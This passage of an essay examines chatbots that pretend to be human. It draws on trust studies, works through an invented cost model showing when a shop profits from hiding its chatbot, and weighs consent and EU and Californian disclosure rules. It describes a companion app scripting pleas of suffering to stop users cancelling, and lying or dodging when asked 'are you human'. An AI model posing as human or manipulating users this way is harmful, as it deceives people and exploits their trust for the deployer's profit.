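He could also feel deceived without ever doubting that Clara is an AI. For example, she might say that she suffers when he is away, and he might keep paying for the app to spare her. If he then learns that the company wrote those pleas to stop people cancelling, he will know that it deliberately misled him and that this cost him money. Emma's customer felt deceived for the same reasons, but was also mistaken about who was typing. He has less to complain of if an update merely changes how Clara talks. The change may break his heart, but nobody has lied to him unless the company promised that she would stay the same.

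The user may not complain in any of these cases. A user described in *Digital Companionship* had a distressing experience with her chatbot but gave it the benefit of the doubt, believing that it hadn't directly intended the harm. Pepper's most attached companions called it deceptive and approved. If attachment makes people more forgiving, the users a false claim could hurt most may be the least likely to report feeling deceived, so a company that relies on complaints may not learn about them.

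## Weighing the harm of pretence against the cost of honesty

A company loses something by telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot, and it may lose more if customers find out for themselves. Hardly any studies measure both losses. The closest comparison concerns people who use AI to do their jobs.

In 13 experiments reported in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), people consistently trusted someone less for admitting to using AI. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants in total, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20% when the designers admitted to using AI.

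Trust still fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. In EGADE's *I Use AI at Work*, Schilke and Reimann add that the loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but they found no such reduction among people who used AI often.

People who kept quiet until someone else exposed them lost even more trust. Schilke told Ober that this was "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned".

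These experiments concern people who use AI at work, not chatbots that pose as people. A student who learns about the grading still has a professor, whereas Emma's customer learns that they were never dealing with a person. The reasons for the lost trust may also not all apply to chatbots. Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), trace it to three doubts. Someone who relies on AI seems to depart from the normal way of doing the job, to put in less effort, and to produce work that doesn't reflect their own judgement.

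Customers are used to chatbots in customer service, and a chatbot can't be lazy, though they may think the company is cutting corners. Doubt about judgement matters more for Daniel's sympathy than for Emma's tracking numbers. Emma's shop may therefore lose less trust by labelling its chatbot honestly than the professor lost. It may lose more if a customer discovers that the chatbot posed as a human, because she was wrong about who she was talking to and not just about how somebody had done their work.

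McGuire and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their readers trusted a company more if it told callers about its telephone chatbot. But all the readers knew about the chatbot, so the study compared openness with secrecy that readers could see. Schilke and Reimann mostly compared openness with saying nothing. The results can both be true, but this contrast doesn't explain the whole difference, because Schilke and Reimann also found a loss of trust when people already knew about the AI.

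In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann suggest that being upfront may be the better policy, because people who are exposed lose more trust than people who disclose. But the decision also depends on how likely people are to find out, since a professor whose AI use is never discovered loses no trust.

### When hiding pays

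In a simple model, let *D* be what the deployer loses by disclosing, *L* what it loses if users discover the pretence, and *p* the chance that they discover it. A deployer that doesn't disclose loses *p* × *L* on average, which is less than *D* only if *p* is below *D*/*L*. That threshold is two in three if *L* is one and a half times *D*, and one in ten if *L* is ten times *D*.

Suppose that labelling Emma as an AI would cost the shop €3 in profit per customer, because some people would give up or order less, and that a customer who discovered the pretence would cost it €12 in future profit. All figures in this example are invented. Hiding that Emma is an AI breaks even if the chance of discovery is 3/12, or 25%. If a customer chats with Emma once and has a 5% chance of discovering the truth, hiding it costs the shop an average of 60 cents and saves it €3.

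The risk of discovery grows with every conversation. If each chat carries a 5% risk, a customer who chats with Emma 20 times has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of never finding out and a 64% chance of finding out. That is far above the break-even point. The average loss rises to €7.70, so the shop would do better to use the label.

However, this assumes that the label costs the shop €3 only once. If regular customers would order less after every conversation with a labelled Emma, the shop gains €3 each time it hides that she is a chatbot. On average, a customer starts 12.8 of the 20 conversations without knowing this, so hiding it brings in about €38.50 per customer.

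| Invented figures | One conversation | 20 conversations, label costs €3 once | 20 conversations, label costs €3 each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain from hiding | €3.00 | €3.00 | €38.50 |
| Chance of discovery | 5% | 64% | 64% |
| Average loss from discovery | €0.60 | €7.70 | €7.70 |
| Result for the shop | +€2.40 | −€4.70 | +€30.80 |

In the last column, the gains and risks of hiding that the chatbot is a machine both add up with each conversation, so hiding it is the better choice as long as the chance of discovery in each conversation is below 25%, however often the customer comes back. The 64% figure changes the decision only if the cost of honesty falls as customers get used to the chatbot.

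It isn't clear that customers' reluctance to deal with a labelled chatbot fades with experience. In the bank study, people who had seen the chatbot complete a task then trusted it with that task, so a labelled Emma could win customers over by finding their parcels. But in the cooperation game, 50 rounds with a good partner didn't overcome people's reluctance to cooperate with a bot. The loss from discovery probably also grows with time, because someone who has chatted with Emma 20 times has more conversations to look back on with embarrassment. At €12, that loss would have to quintuple for honesty to be more profitable in the last column.

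The 64% figure also depends on every customer running the same risk in each conversation. Suppose instead that half of them have a 10% chance of discovering the pretence in each conversation and the other half never notice. The average is still 5%, but only 44% of customers find out within 20 conversations. A newspaper article can raise that share, since all the customers could learn of the pretence on the same morning. With 100,000 customers, the shop could then lose €1.2 million at once, which is harder to survive than the same loss spread over ten years.

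So far Emma has only kept quiet. If a customer asks whether she is human, a false claim probably makes discovery less likely than a dodge does, but it also gives people more to resent. Suppose that 40% of customers who get a dodge eventually discover the truth, and each discovery costs the shop €10. Suppose also that 25% of those who get a lie discover it, and each discovery costs €20. The dodge then costs the shop an average of €4 per customer who asks, and the lie costs €5. Lying costs less than dodging only if it reduces the chance of discovery by a larger factor than it increases the loss from each discovery. Researchers haven't measured either factor.

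Customers who suspect that Emma is a chatbot but never find out also cost the shop money. They may ask for a human or end up less satisfied, like the people in *Chatbots in Disguise* who didn't know what they were dealing with. If 30% of customers have such doubts and each costs the shop €2, hiding costs an extra 60 cents per customer. In the example with one conversation, this lowers the break-even chance of discovery from 25% to 20%.

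### Why the published results don't fit

One obstacle to replacing the invented figures with experimental results is that the experiments measured different things. The loan calls measured purchases, which disclosure cut by four-fifths, while McGuire's readers rated their trust and the German students chose pictures of overlapping circles. To convert trust into money, the shop would need to know how many orders it loses when trust falls by one point. That number could be very small, since trust fell in De Cicco's first experiment while people's intention to buy hardly changed.

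Standardised effect sizes such as Cohen's *d* don't solve the problem, because they don't measure how much a difference matters. A fall of 0.3 in trust might mean that a shop loses a few orders, while an equal fall in closeness might mean that a lonely man loses the only comfort he had that evening.

Percentages can also mislead, because they depend on how the scale is numbered. A fall from 5 to 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7 is a fall of 16%, but if the same scale were numbered from 0 to 6, it would be a fall from 4 to 3.2, or 20%. Neither figure is the share of the professor's students who would leave the course.

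Measuring the effects so early probably makes hiding a chatbot's identity look better than it is. A borrower who dislikes machines hangs up within seconds, so a short experiment records much of the business lost through disclosure. The harm from a lie can take longer to appear, as it did in the trust game of Schweitzer and colleagues. An experiment lasting a few minutes would miss most of that harm, which matters to a shop because it cares about the following year.

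The chance of discovery is hardest to estimate, partly because people find out in different ways. About two-thirds of HeartBot's users, and two-thirds of the people who talked to Sara without being told it was a chatbot, did not take it for a human. If those figures are typical, 5% per conversation is far too low. But many of these people recognised the chatbot themselves and may have felt only mild annoyance, while a customer who learns the truth from a newspaper after months of friendly chats may never come back. A better model would multiply the chance of each way of finding out by the loss it causes, then add up the results. Multiplying the high chance of early recognition by the heavy loss from late exposure would greatly overstate the expected loss from hiding the chatbot.

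A company could measure both the harm of pretence and the cost of honesty in one long trial. It would label its chatbot for a random half of its customers, tell the other half after six months, and compare the two groups' orders for another year. It would have to count the customers who leave before the six months are up, because some of them will have discovered the truth on their own. The company would also be deceiving thousands of people who hadn't agreed to take part, much as the Zurich researchers did on Reddit.

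### Who gains and who pays

The break-even rule, which depends on the chance of discovery, covers only what is good for the shop. A customer who believes Emma is human loses a week waiting for her parcel whether or not she ever learns the truth. Gausen and colleagues list other harms of this kind, such as sharing sensitive information, relying too much on an AI's advice or falling for a fraud.

In the example with a single conversation, hiding that Emma is a chatbot earned the shop €2.40 on average. If believing Emma is human costs the customer €4, the shop and the customer are together €1.60 worse off, but the shop still has a reason to hide the truth. It would take the customer's €4 into account only if the customer noticed the loss, blamed the shop and went elsewhere.

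Users sometimes gain from the pretence too. Both players scored more in the cooperation game when the bot passed as human, and the German students felt closer to partners they believed were human. In such cases, a rule that forces disclosure takes a benefit away from users as well as deployers.

The risks are still unequal. If Daniel finds out he was deceived, the support service loses one user out of thousands, but the discovery may spoil his memory of the conversation that got him through his divorce. The service also took that risk on his behalf, deciding that feeling better that evening was worth the chance of feeling worse if he found out later.

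Some of the harm falls on people who had nothing to do with the conversation, such as the human agents and honest companies that customers then distrust, and deployers don't count this harm when they weigh pretence against honesty.

Companies that disclose their chatbots may also lose business to those that don't. Schilke and Reimann warn that the penalty for disclosure can encourage concealment and punish those who follow the rules, even when their work is just as good. A shop might be willing to label Emma as a chatbot if its competitors labelled theirs too, but refuse to be the first. Every shop could then keep hiding its chatbot, even though most would prefer that none did.

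Fear of losing a good reputation restrains only deployers that have one. A swindler who changes his phone number every week loses almost nothing when a victim finds out. His *D*/*L* is therefore greater than one, so he gains from hiding the truth even if every victim eventually discovers it.

### A right to know

Some people would object to hiding that a chatbot is an AI even if a careful study showed that doing so left people better off on average. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* give three reasons why people should know when they are dealing with an AI. Knowing this helps them make informed decisions, judge how far to rely on the system, and avoid misinformation or deception.

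The first two reasons depend partly on how people react. If a chatbot gave better advice than a human, but people ignored the advice once they knew its source, knowing would make their decisions worse. An argument that users have a right to know, however they react, has to start from their control over their own choices. The customer chooses how long to wait, how polite to be and whether to mention her daughter partly based on who she thinks she is talking to. A shop that misleads her about this uses her courtesy and patience for its own purposes. She has grounds for complaint even if the parcel arrives on time and she never reads the newspaper.

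One objection is that companies keep many things from their customers. A call centre agent may use a false first name, and software may print the director's signature on a letter. Hardly anyone thinks customers have a right to know about all of these. Defenders of a right to know can reply that whether an agent is human is different because it affects what people do, and cite the disclosure experiments as proof. If people hang up, cooperate less or write less once they know they are dealing with a chatbot, then the fact matters to them. On this view, customers have a stronger claim to the truth when a company expects to lose more by telling it.

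I think this reply is partly right, but a customer's reaction doesn't by itself give her a right to be told. Some customers would hang up on a human agent if they knew her religion or where her parents were born, and they have no right to know either. A reaction may be plain prejudice, as Rahwan thought it was in the cooperation game. The customer has a stronger claim to know whether she is dealing with a person or a chatbot, because they can offer her different things. A person can decide to ring the depot, feel bound by a promise or know what a divorce is like. The claim is therefore strong for Daniel's user and weaker for somebody who only wants the opening hours.

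Even so, a company could respect the right to know and still take advantage of its users. Krook argues that chatbots can manipulate people who know they are talking to an AI, and mentions evidence that labels can deepen trust in a system.

### Agreeing to be misled

Some people might give up the right to know they are talking to a machine in return for a better result. A man who finds comfort only in human company may prefer to believe that the chatbot Daniel is a person, and someone who keeps losing points by distrusting bots might be glad if a program hid what it was. If they agree to this in advance, it is harder to say that anyone has wronged them.

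Asking for permission before each conversation would give the secret away, so the researchers behind the cooperation game proposed asking the public for general permission. Scientific American points out that this raises its own ethical problems. One is that the public can't consent on behalf of an individual. If 80% of people were happy to be misled, the other 20% would still not have agreed to it, and a chatbot usually can't identify which group a caller belongs to.

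A general permission is also vague. The same person may not care who books a restaurant table but care very much who answers at two in the morning. People can't easily withdraw a permission mid-conversation when they don't know that the deployer is using it. Anyone who remembers giving it also has a reason to doubt every stranger in a chat window, which could spoil the comfort the pretence was meant to provide.

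It would be more practical to ask people whether they agree not to be told. When someone registers, a support service could explain that some replies come from trained volunteers and others from an AI, and ask whether they agree not to know which. Patients in drug trials similarly agree not to know whether their pills contain the drug. A user who agreed would be uncertain, but not deceived. The agreement would allow the service not to say who wrote a reply, but it wouldn't allow a chatbot to make up personal experiences, such as a divorce.

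Users could then withdraw their consent to the pretence by sincerely asking whether the chatbot is human. Gausen and colleagues observe that the same user may want immersion at one moment and clarity at another, and they propose that a chatbot should identify itself when asked, which allows for both. Still, people often register with a support service when they are in distress. They may tick whatever box gets them a reply soonest, or fear that insisting on a human will mean a longer wait. A service could reduce this problem by asking them again when they are calmer.

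### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that people learn at the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The grace period that ended on 2 December 2026 covered only the marking of AI-generated content. Under guidelines that the Commission published on 20 July 2026, a chatbot must also clearly identify itself when a user asks, according to *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. California's rules are more piecemeal. According to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), nobody may use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order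 to sell them something, and a companion chatbot needs a disclosure if it would mislead a reasonable person. The companion rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd's *SB 243*. The governor approved AB 1609, a law on customer service chatbots, on 28 September 2026. It will require large businesses to disclose these chatbots from 2027, according to Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) describes a broader bill that would have required bots to answer truthfully about their identity, but it stalled in another committee in August 2025.

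The European duty falls on the provider, which can be a shop that has a chatbot developed and puts it into service under its own name. Such a shop can't rely on customers to work out what Emma is, because the Commission wants the exception for obvious cases read narrowly. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* advises companies to assume that help-desk assistants won't qualify for it.

AKOS considers "I am a digital assistant" too vague, and it rejects as inadequate both a notice in the terms of use and a general statement that a website's services use AI. A support service that asked users to agree not to be told who was replying would therefore probably break the European rules, however carefully it explained the choice.

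Under the law, a shop that hides its chatbot risks a fine as well as the loss it would suffer if customers found out, and inspectors have a reason to look for the pretence. The law also helps honest shops by requiring their competitors to label their chatbots. Schilke and Reimann found that mandatory disclosure reduced trust just as voluntary disclosure did, so customers may still trust a labelled Emma less than a supposed human, but they will have fewer hidden chatbots to turn to instead.

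Whether the fine deters companies depends on how often the authorities impose it. Suppose the shop has an annual turnover of €20 million and 100,000 customers who each chat with Emma once, so hiding that Emma is a chatbot earns it €240,000. A fine of 3% of turnover would be €600,000. On average, the shop would still gain from hiding it if the chance of receiving the full fine was below 40%. Companies have little experience to base an estimate of that chance on, because national authorities do most of the enforcing and the duty has applied for only four months.
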